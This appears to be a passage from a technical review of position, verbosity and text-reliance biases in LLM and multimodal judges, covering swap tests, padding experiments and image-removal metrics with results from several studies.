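Human raters can share a judge's weakness, which then raises the judge's agreement with them. If annotators tended to prefer longer captions, a judge that only measured length would agree with them often, and a more careful judge would score lower. The mix of test items can also hide a judge's reliance on text. If the answer that contradicts the picture is usually also the worse written one, a judge can identify it from the text alone. To learn what a verdict depends on, researchers have to change one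 feature of an item, such as the order of the answers, and see whether the verdict changes.

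## Experiments that swap the order of answers or lengthen them

Swapping two answers does not change their content, so a judge that changes its verdict after a swap must be responding to the order or varying at random. The effect of length is harder to isolate because longer answers often have more content, and findings on length conflict more sharply than findings on order.

### The swap test

A researcher shows the judge output A followed by output B and records the winner, then repeats the same prompt in a fresh conversation with B first. The researcher must then convert each verdict from a position to an output, because "the first one is better" means A in the first run and B in the second.

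Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and always names a winner:

| Winner with A first | Winner with B first | Pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 38 | Consistent verdict for A |
| B | B | 32 | Consistent verdict for B |
| A | B | 24 | First place won both times |
| B | A | 6 | Second place won both times |

Consistency is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, here 70 per cent. The flip rate is the share on which the winner changed, here 30 per cent. First-place preference is the share of all verdicts that went to whichever output came first. Each of the 70 consistent pairs contributes one such verdict and each of the 24 first-place pairs contributes two, which makes 118 out of 200, or 59 per cent. With $n$ pairs, of which $F$ went to first place both times and $S$ to second place both times:

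$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{F+S}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{first-place preference} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F-S}{2n}$$

The flip rate counts noise as well as position bias. A judge that chose at random would flip on half the pairs, but its flips would favour first and second place about equally. In the example, a bias towards first place can't explain the 6 pairs on which the judge chose the second answer in both orders. If noise produced those, it probably also produced about 6 of the 24 on which the judge chose the first answer both times, leaving roughly 18 flips due to position bias.

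Researchers can also estimate the noise by repeating the test without swapping the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of text judges. Two small or mid-priced models, Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7, had almost the same flip rate on MT-bench, at 18.9 and 18.1 per cent. But 99.5 per cent of Qwen's repeated verdicts matched its majority verdict, so nearly all its flips must have come from the order. For MiniMax the figure was 94.3 per cent, so noise probably explains a good part of its flips.

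The audit also reports position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that answer A wins. The distance was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.020 for MiniMax. Qwen's score is more than half its flip rate, which would be impossible if every verdict named a winner. Ties may explain this, since they push answer A's share of wins below 0.5 even when a judge favors neither position. The repeated runs are therefore firmer evidence than the position-bias score.

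The flip rate also depends on which pairs of answers the judge compares. When Norman and colleagues switched from MT-bench to JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers, the average flip rate of 17 judges rose from 9.9 to 17.3 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled, from 12.7 to 38.0 per cent. But the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest judges in the audit, fell from just under 4 per cent to about 2 per cent.

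Identical answers are a poor test of position bias if the judge may declare a tie, because a tie is then the obvious verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five text judges pairs of identical answers, and the first answer won at most 4 percentage points more often than the second. Yet one of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict on 12.2 per cent of ordinary MT-bench pairs when the order was swapped in the audit by Norman and colleagues. Preference data more often contains answers that differ but are about equally good, and position can affect the verdict more in those cases.

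### Position bias in judges of images

Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA copied "ABCD" from ranking prompts, which they attribute to a limited ability to follow complex instructions. Putting more examples in the prompt reduced the copying. In pair comparison, LLaVA and CogVLM, another open model, also kept choosing the answer in the same position.

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on generated images. Each item has a text prompt and two images, one of them verifiably better. The researchers ran three open models with the better image first and then with it second. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent on pairs where one image fits the prompt better and on pairs where one image has visible defects, such as a distorted hand.

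| Judge | Kind of pair | Better image first | Better image second |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | Fit to prompt | 75.8 | 34.8 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | Defects | 91.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Fit to prompt | 31.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Defects | 5.7 | 41.5 |
| Idefics2-8B | Fit to prompt | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | Defects | 49.0 | 43.2 |

InternVL favoured the first image and Qwen-VL the second, so no single correction would work for both. Idefics2 looks steadier, but its verdicts may still depend on the order, because a judge can be equally accurate in both orders while getting different pairs wrong in each.

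The effect was large enough to change a ranking. When the better image came first, InternVL scored 75.8 per cent on fit to the prompt, which would put it ahead of GPT-4V (66.1) and Gemini Ultra (67.2). Its average over both orders was 55.3, well below either. The swap test did not include GPT-4o or the other commercial judges, so its results don't cover the models that researchers most often used for labelling.

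Small open models have the same weakness when they judge text answers about images. In a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges of chart captions and answers to questions about charts. They swapped the order of the answers in each pair and checked whether the decision changed. They also measured length bias by checking whether a judge's wrong choices were related to the length of the answers. The table covers the ten judges that kept to the required output format more than half the time.

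| Judge | Position bias (%) | Length bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8 | 21.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 35.9 | 24.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 39.6 | 76.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 42.5 | 21.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 45.5 | 37.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 50.6 | 27.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 59.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.9 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 79.2 | 64.3 |

These flip rates are very high. The judges could answer "A", "B" or "tie", and a judge that guessed with no preference for either position would flip on at most two thirds of pairs on average. XGen-MM and LLaVA-Next flipped more often than that, although nearly all their outputs were in the right format, so they must have chosen by position on many pairs. The most consistent judge still flipped on more than a third of pairs.

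More recent work suggests the problem persists in at least some models. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) includes a swap test alongside its main experiments, which remove or mismatch parts of the judge's input. Five judges compared 200 pairs of good answers to questions about images, and the share of preferences that stayed the same after the swap varied widely from judge to judge. Since both answers in each pair were good, many of the choices were close, and some of the flips were probably noise.

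The low flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on text are a reason to expect the best current models to do well on images too, but a text audit can't confirm this. On a generation task, the judge has to keep track of which image came first, and Chen, Du and colleagues suspect that the open models failed to do so.

### Lengthening an answer without improving it

A lengthening test compares an answer with a longer version that has the same content. The longer version should add no new detail, unlike in a test of informativeness bias.

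Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without seeing the images, while keeping their meaning. The average score on the five-point scale rose by 0.6 points when GPT-4V was the judge and by 0.75 when Gemini was. These are large gains, but length may not explain all of them. GPT-4 could have improved the wording as it rewrote, and a clearer answer may deserve a higher score. GPT-4V may also have favored the rewrites because they came from a closely related model.

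Lee and colleagues controlled the added text more tightly. They added redundant or filler sentences to 200 answers by hand, then showed the judges each original and its padded version in both orders so that position could not affect the result. They measured robustness as the share of cases in which the judge preferred the original. The judges did worse on this than on the swap test, and some strongly favoured the padded answers.

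Lee and colleagues conclude that image judges are more vulnerable to verbosity than to position, but the two scores have different baselines. Because the judge had to choose a winner, one that rated padded and unpadded answers equally would have to pick at random and would score only 50 per cent for robustness to verbosity. The same judge could score close to 100 per cent on the swap test if one answer in each pair was clearly better. The finding that some judges strongly favour padding is more secure because it does not depend on this comparison.

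The length scores from Laskar and colleagues are harder to interpret because they come from ordinary, unpadded answers by two models. A choice counts as wrong if it differs from that of GPT-4o or LLaVA-Critic-70B, a large open judge. If both of those judges favour long answers, the measure will miss the same bias in the smaller models. If the score is the share of wrong choices that went to the longer answer, as the description suggests, an unbiased judge would score near 50 per cent, not near 0. Qwen2-VL-7B, which the researchers rank as least biased at 21.5 per cent, might instead favour short answers.

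LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest length bias of the ten models in the table, even though it agreed with the reference judges more often than any other small model, on 75 to 80 per cent of pairs, and had the third-lowest flip rate. A developer who chose a judge by accuracy and flip rate would probably have picked it.

### Why two studies of text judges disagree about length

Two text studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about verbosity bias. Norman and colleagues found it below 0.011 in all 21 judges and suggest that people who validate judges under standard rubrics no longer need to focus on it. Soumik found a strong preference for longer answers in three of five judges. Norman and colleagues also tested all five of these judges, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

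| Judge | Soumik: padded pairs | Norman and colleagues: ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The columns measure different things. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the longer version won minus the share in which the shorter one won, so +0.40 could mean that the longer version won 60 per cent of pairs, the shorter won 20 per cent and the rest were tied. With 50 pairs, a score could be off by up to about 0.25, so the small negative values for GPT-4o and Claude are hard to distinguish from zero.

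Norman and colleagues used the ordinary answers in MT-bench, which differ in quality as well as length. Their score is the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

A judge can score high on the first measure and low on the second. Suppose a judge picks the better answer whenever there is one, and favours the longer answer by a margin of 0.40 when the two are equally good. The answers in a padded pair are always equally good, so the margin on padded pairs is 0.40. If only one in ten ordinary pairs has equally good answers, the margin across all ordinary pairs is 0.04.

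That probably accounts for only part of the gap. Norman and colleagues describe the human labels in MT-bench as balanced between A, B and tie, which suggests that around a third of the pairs are close. By the same reasoning, a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro should show a correlation of very roughly 0.1. Ordinary pairs differ less in length than padded ones, which would lower the figure, but probably not to the 0.0025 reported in the audit. Even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation if the longer answers in the set tend to be better.

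The audit's correlations are also smaller than chance alone would usually produce. Across 2,391 pairs, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, and all 21 judges had correlations roughly half that size or smaller. One possible cause is a data-processing error. The audit showed each pair in both orders. If a program translates the verdicts back to the original answers but leaves the length differences in the order shown, every consistent pair counts once as a preference for the longer answer and once as a preference for the shorter one, and the correlation almost vanishes whatever the judge prefers. Nothing in the paper establishes that this happened, but the mistake is easy to make, and Soumik had to correct an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would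 let others check.

The studies also differ in other ways. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning and used a single prompt, and they warn that the result may not hold for other prompts or for multimodal judging. In Soumik's study, a Gemini model wrote the padding, which may have led the Gemini judges to favor it, though Llama showed an even stronger preference for it.

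Padded answers are the more relevant test for labelling preference pairs, because two samples from one model are often close in quality. Favouring short answers in response would be a mistake, however. When Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40 per cent of their length, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

### Judging both orders as a remedy

The usual defence against position bias is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and keep only the verdicts that agree. In the invented example, this keeps 70 verdicts and removes the 30 that changed with the order. It would remove every verdict from a judge that always picked the first output.

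The filter is weaker against noise. A judge that guessed at random would pick the same answer in both orders about half the time, so about 50 of its 100 verdicts would pass the filter despite being uninformative. The filter also keeps wrong verdicts when the judge repeats them in both orders.

Running both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, and the filter also discards correct verdicts. When a pair has a right answer and the judge flips, one of its two verdicts was right, so a single run in random order would have been right on about 15 of the 30 flipped pairs. Soumik's comparison of two benchmarks shows that whether it makes sense to discard those verdicts depends on the data. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed between the two orders. The table gives the percentage agreement with each benchmark's labels.

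| Judge | MT-bench, one order | MT-bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Human raters called some of the MT-bench pairs ties, so a tie is sometimes the right verdict. All five judges improved slightly on these pairs, but only Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one that is superficially attractive, so a tie is always wrong, and every judge lost accuracy.

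The LLMBar losses are partly due to the scoring, which counts a withheld verdict as an error. A developer building a dataset can instead drop the pair, which avoids adding a wrong label. But the pairs whose verdicts flip when the answers are swapped tend to be the close ones, so dropping them leaves mostly easy comparisons.

A better prompt can reduce the number of ties. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged MT-bench answers in both orders with a plain prompt, 32.8 per cent of comparisons ended in a tie. When Soumik also asked it to reason step by step and score the answers on a rubric, the share fell to 12.5 per cent, and agreement with human raters rose from 58.8 to 69.5 per cent.

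Ranking models doesn't require discarding any verdicts. If every pair is judged in both orders and both verdicts count, each model gets the advantage of first place equally often. This works only if the two orders are used equally. Pu and colleagues switched the positions in their experiments and took the majority of three runs, but three runs can't be split evenly between two orders. If output A came first in two of the runs, a judge that always chose the first output would vote for A twice and B once, so A would win only because of its position.

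None of these methods corrects for length, because the longer answer is still longer after a swap. A judge that always prefers the padded version has a flip rate of zero, so all its verdicts pass the filter. In Soumik's tests, judging both orders changed the length scores by at most 0.16, and no strategy reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. Filtering can even increase the share of verdicts decided by length. If length decided 21 of the 70 consistent verdicts in the invented example, those 21 make up 21 per cent of the original pairs but 30 per cent of the pairs that remain.

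## Experiments that remove or replace the image

A judge that relies on the question and the answers should be about as accurate without the image. Zou and colleagues removed the image for six judges, and GPT-4o lost only 1 to 3 points of accuracy. This is strong evidence of text reliance, but it is not conclusive, because accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change, and a judge can often recognise the better answer from the text alone.

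### Accuracy with and without the image

The image reliance score (IRS) is the accuracy that a judge gains from having the image:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}(\text{question, image, answers}) - \text{Acc}(\text{question, answers})$$

Zou and colleagues measured it on 7,756 pairs about images from MLLM-as-a-Judge, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, which contains only pairs that several small models got wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

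| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no image | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 | 61.12 | 57.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 | 56.25 | 53.71 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28 | 62.46 | 59.46 | 55.44 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 | 65.48 | 56.01 | 54.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 59.96 | 48.83 | 46.31 |
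| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 | 53.32 | 44.76 | 42.63 |

GPT-4o's image reliance score is 0.99 points on the first benchmark and 3.20 on the second, and the highest score in the table is 4.02. Two of the LLaVA models did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

One objection to these experiments is that the text alone may be enough to pick the better answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, point out that in curated pairs the answer that fits the image is usually also the more fluent one.

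This explains why accuracy without the image is well above 50 per cent, but not why accuracy with the image is so low. Even with the image, GPT-4o got a third of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs wrong. If it had used the image to correct half of those errors, its image reliance score would have been about 18. Some of the errors must be matters of taste or mistakes in the human labels, which no image could settle, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them are.

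Another weakness of the score is that gains and losses cancel out. If the image corrects the verdict on 11 pairs in 100 and spoils it on 10, the image reliance score is 1, the same as if the image had corrected one verdict and spoiled none, although 21 verdicts changed.

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found that adding a picture changed about a fifth of models' labels in a related task, but the changes largely cancelled out, so agreement with human annotators barely changed. They gave thirteen models 200 English sentences, each with a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", and asked how figurative or literal the phrase was in that sentence. The sentence alone is enough to determine the answer. A picture of the correct reading changed 20.5 per cent of the labels, and a picture of the opposite reading changed 19.4 per cent. Agreement with human annotators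 was 54.4 per cent with no picture, 53.7 per cent with the matching picture and 54.7 per cent with the misleading one.

Some of those changes reflect a general sensitivity to the prompt. When Omar and colleagues kept the picture and deleted only the instruction to ignore it, 11.6 per cent of the labels changed. Their task also differs from judging answers about a picture, where the image is supposed to matter. But the result shows that a near-zero difference in accuracy is weak evidence that a model ignored the image. A count of changed verdicts, reported next to the image reliance score, would show whether it did.

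How researchers handle ties can reverse the conclusion. Chen and colleagues ran an early version of the test on a tenth of their data. Excluding ties, GPT-4V matched people on 86.8 per cent of pairs without the image, compared with 77.3 per cent with the image on the full set. Including ties, its accuracy was 49.1 per cent without the image and 63.6 per cent with it. Without the image, GPT-4V also returned verdicts on only 355 of the 425 pairs in the sample, and these may have been the easier ones.

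### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues then asked what the judges were using instead of the image. A typical rubric lists accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and only accuracy requires seeing the image. The researchers gave GPT-4o the question and the two answers without the image, and told it to ignore correctness and pick the more informative answer on the remaining criteria.

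They used these labels to split the benchmark. In 68 per cent of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people had preferred the more informative answer. In the other 32 per cent they had preferred the less informative one, presumably because the fuller answer contained mistakes. Informativeness bias (IB) is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less}}$$

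$\text{Acc}_{\text{more}}$ is accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{less}}$ is accuracy on the pairs where they preferred the less informative one. A judge that picks at random has a bias of 0, and one that always picks the more informative answer has a bias of 100.

GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3 per cent of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3 per cent, well below chance, of those where they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59.0 points. Over the whole benchmark, it therefore picked the more informative answer in about 82 per cent of pairs, while people picked it in 68 per cent. Preference data labelled by GPT-4o would favour detail more than human labels do, and a reward model trained on such data could learn to score the text without using the image.

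#### How the mix of pairs sets the accuracy

A judge's overall accuracy depends on how often detail is misleading. If $m$ is the share of pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer, then

$$\text{Acc} = (1-m)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{more}} + m\,\text{Acc}_{\text{less}}$$

The benchmark's pairs are split 68 to 32 between the two groups, which gives GPT-4o an overall accuracy of $0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 \approx 66.4$ per cent, matching the measured 66.45 apart from rounding. With an even split, it would be $0.5 \times 85.3 + 0.5 \times 26.3 = 55.8$ per cent. Zou and colleagues confirmed this by discarding pairs until the groups were the same size, which lowered the judges' accuracy to around 55 per cent.

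The table shows the same calculation for other judges and for a hypothetical judge that always picks the more informative answer. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | People preferred more informative | People preferred less informative | Benchmark mix | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more informative | 100 | 0 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
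| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 65.3 | 55.8 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 59.2 | 53.9 |

The imaginary judge uses neither the image nor any check of the facts, yet it scores higher than every real judge in the table at the benchmark's mix. An accuracy of 66 per cent on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a judge can verify answers against an image. The mix also affects comparisons between judges. GPT-4o leads Phi-4-multimodal by 7 points on the benchmark as published, but by only 2 points at an even mix.

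Zou and colleagues think the even mix better reflects a judge's ability. It is a fair choice for testing whether judges use the image, but there is no natural mix. A developer whose answers are mostly accurate and differ mainly in helpfulness can expect a result closer to the higher figure. If the developer is instead collecting preference pairs to stop a model from inventing details, the result will likely be lower, because the more detailed answer in those pairs is often wrong.

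The mix also affects the image reliance score. Zou and colleagues found that removing the image increased informativeness bias in every judge, by up to 18.6 points. Suppose a hypothetical judge's bias grows by 10 points without the image, and its image reliance score is 1. At the 68/32 mix, the image must have raised its accuracy by 7.8 points where detail was misleading and lowered it by 2.2 points elsewhere. At an even mix, the same judge would have an image reliance score of 2.8. The judges therefore use the image to resist misleading detail, though not nearly enough, and the benchmark average hides much of that use.

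#### Who decided which answer was informative

GPT-4o was both a judge in the experiment and the source of the informativeness labels. To check the labels, Zou and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs from each benchmark on the text alone. GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs on 91 and 94 per cent of pairs, with Cohen's kappa of 0.82 and 0.88. GPT-4o's bias score could still be inflated if the same preferences affected both its labels and its judgements, but the other judges also scored between about 30 and 60, so this can't be the main cause of the measured bias.

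A more serious problem is that the labels may not isolate detail. The labelling prompt asked GPT-4o to consider relevance, completeness and conciseness as well as depth and detail, so an answer could win because it addressed the question more clearly, even with fewer facts. The labels are probably closer to "better, judging by the text alone" than to "more detailed". If so, the experiment is still good evidence that the judges rely on the text, but weaker evidence that detail in particular attracts them.

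The calculation also treats human labels as correct, and random mistakes in them produce a bias score even for a perfect judge. Suppose the more informative answer is better in 725 of 1,000 pairs, and people mislabel 10 per cent of all pairs at random. Their labels will favour the more informative answer in 680 pairs, the same share as in the benchmark. A perfect judge will agree with 96 per cent of those labels but with only 77 per cent of the other 320, because mislabelled pairs make up a larger part of the smaller group. The calculation would therefore give this unbiased judge an informativeness bias of 19 points.

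This could account for part of GPT-4o's 59 points, but not most of them. Zou and colleagues also reduced the problem by reviewing the data and correcting labels they considered wrong. In one VL-RewardBench item, for example, annotators had preferred an answer that described a single track in the snow when the photograph showed several. Such corrections are reasonable, but it would have been safer for an independent group to make them, because Zou and colleagues were also testing whether judges neglect the image.

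#### Separating detail from length

More informative answers are usually longer, so informativeness bias might just be verbosity bias. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordy phrasing but no new information, then kept only the pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 58.6 to 45.5 on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7 and from 31.6 to 26.0 on the same two benchmarks.

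About three quarters of GPT-4o's bias therefore remained once length was equal. The exact share is uncertain because padding also makes an answer clumsier, and a judge may reject it for that reason. The test by Zou and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias, because it never varies length while holding information constant. The padding test by Lee and colleagues did, and it showed that some judges can favor an answer for its length alone.

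### Judges that see correctly and still choose wrongly

The judge that accepted an invented park name could answer the question correctly itself. Zou and colleagues give further examples of this. In one, the task was to describe a photograph of a black cat lying on a black laptop. Phi-4-multimodal preferred a description that mentioned the cat's attentive ears but called the computer silver over a plainer description without the error. When the model was asked to describe the photograph, it wrote that the laptop was black.

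Cases like this show that the failure happens, but not how often. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* counts such failures for two models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers took correct answers and changed only a visual detail, such as a colour, number or position, leaving the reasoning intact. They counted an error when a judge scored the altered answer at least as high as the correct one. For each error, they then asked the judge about the picture directly.

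| Judge | All errors (% of pairs) | Misread the picture | Read the picture correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 |

Both models could correctly answer the question about the picture in more than half of the cases they misjudged. This split is approximate, because a model can answer a direct question correctly by luck, and because a tied score counts as an error even though the judge did not prefer the wrong answer. Larger models probably misread fewer pictures, so a larger share of their errors would occur despite reading the picture correctly.

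The judges picked the correct answer more than 80 per cent of the time when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning. Their accuracy dropped by over 10 per cent when the reasoning was sound and only the visual detail was wrong. A fault in the text gives the judge a reason to reject the answer. Researchers exploit the same reliance on text when they attach a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer.

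### Removing or mismatching one input at a time

The pairs in these benchmarks were not written to require the image. Lee and colleagues addressed this in MM-JudgeBias by creating new questions for images from 29 existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted three questions per image, and twelve human reviewers chose the best and rejected it if someone could answer it without the image. Three models then wrote the responses. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of nine changes to the judge's input. The researchers tested 26 models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning.

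MM-JudgeBias uses score evaluation instead of pair comparison. The judge scores a response from 1 to 10 with its proper question and image, then scores the identical response after a change to the input. For five of the changes the score ought to fall:

- a black image replaces the real one
- the question is blank
- the question is blank and the image is black
- a question from another sample replaces the real one
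- an image from another sample replaces the real one

It should stay the same for the other four changes, which were appending a description of the image to the question, adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task, applying visual effects such as rotation, and writing words onto the image.

#### The Bias-Deviation score

For changes that should lower the score, Lee and colleagues calculate Bias-Deviation (BD):

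$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right]$$

Here $y$ is the original score, $\hat{y}$ is the score after the change, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all responses that originally scored more than 1. The fraction is the number of points the judge took off divided by the number it could have taken off, and a high value is good despite the metric's name.

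For example, a response that scores 9 with its image and 7 with a black one loses 2 of the 8 points it could lose, which gives 0.25. A response that falls from 6 to 1 gives 1, and one that rises from 8 to 9 gives 0 because the formula ignores increases. The average of the three is about 0.42.

Since increases don't count against decreases, random variation alone produces a Bias-Deviation above zero. A judge that ignored the image and gave each response 8 or 6 at random would lower its score from 8 to 6 in a quarter of cases. Each such drop counts as 2/7, so the judge's Bias-Deviation would be about 0.07. Values below 0.1 are therefore hard to distinguish from no reaction.

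A companion measure, Bias-Conformity, applies to changes that should make no difference, and equals 1 when the score stays exactly the same. Its averages for the four harmless changes were between 0.835 and 0.905, so most judges were fairly stable. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 1 on Bias-Conformity and 0 on Bias-Deviation, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

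#### Results

The table shows Bias-Deviation for a selection of the judges. The last row is the average over all of them. GPT-4o was not tested.

| Judge | Black image | Wrong image | No question | No question, black image | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.987 |
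| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.571 | 0.838 | 0.990 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.354 | 0.596 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.236 | 0.337 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.992 |
| Average, all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.317 | 0.547 | 0.976 |

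When the image was replaced with a black one, the average judge deducted only 29 per cent of the points it could have deducted. This is equivalent to lowering a response's score from 8 to 6 when the visual evidence for it is gone. Gemini 3 Pro would lower the same score to below 2, and GPT-5.1 would lower it to about 6.7.

The wrong-image column is this benchmark's best evidence that judges rely on text. A judge shown a black image might reasonably guess what the original showed, but a wrong image doesn't match the response. Judges reacted more strongly to a wrong image than to a black one, yet the average was still only 0.516. When the question was wrong instead, nearly every judge gave close to the lowest possible score. The same models almost always catch a mismatch between two pieces of text but often miss one between text and image.

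In one published case, a judge noticed the mismatch between the image and the question but disregarded it, so better vision would not have helped. The question asked whether a sum of figures in a financial report agreed with the reported budget. Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge remarked that the image was unrelated, decided that this didn't affect the task, and then checked whether the response was consistent with itself.

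The differences between developers are large and don't follow general ability. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong reasoning models, but both reacted less to a wrong image than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 0.809 with reasoning. Larger size didn't reliably help. LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained to judge, scored 0.238 on black images in its 7-billion-parameter version and 0.147 in its 72-billion-parameter version. Extended reasoning helped the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose black-image score rose from 0.113 to 0.391. All these models have since been superseded, and the table doesn't show whether a newer flagship will behave more like Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1.

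#### Whether a blank image makes the task impossible

The black-image test makes the debatable assumption that a good judge gives a low score when it can't verify a response. A person shown a black picture might suspect a technical fault and refuse to give a score, but the original prompt did not allow refusals. A judge that had to choose a number might reasonably have graded what it could still assess, such as the arithmetic.

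Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three judges that could answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini answered "N/A" on 87.3 per cent of items with neither question nor image, but on only 8.8 per cent of items with a black image and 4.0 per cent of items with a wrong image. On the black-image items it scored, its Bias-Deviation was 0.123, compared with 0.111 in the original run. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking abstained on 16.1 per cent of black-image items and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 4.9 per cent.

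The objection therefore holds for the items with neither question nor image, where GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL mostly answered "N/A" once the prompt allowed it. Their low scores on those items came partly from having to give a number. The objection largely fails for black images, which the three judges continued to grade. However, the new prompt offered "N/A" for an instruction or response that was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess, and did not mention the image. The judges might have abstained more often if it had listed a missing image as a reason.

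### When a low score doesn't mean the judge ignored the image

A judge can react to the removal of an image without having used the image well. Khanbayov and Kurban studied a more precise test, in which the judge reads reasoning that makes one false claim about a picture, such as a wrong value in a chart. The researchers then edit the picture to make the claim true and leave the text unchanged. A judge that checks the claim against the picture should change its verdict.

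Khanbayov and Kurban's grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change when the picture is only re-encoded. A judge that ignores the picture scores 0, but so does one that uses the picture and misses the edit. To distinguish these cases, they also had the judge score the correct passage and the false one with the original picture. The passages are equally plausible as text, so a judge that ignores the picture would prefer the correct one at most half the time.

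On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the correct passage every time, yet its grounding score was 0.00. The grounding score alone would have wrongly suggested that the model ignored the picture. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o preferred the correct passage 65 per cent of the time and had a grounding score of 0.43, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 87 per cent and 0.70. These averages are rough because two of the datasets have 22 items or fewer.

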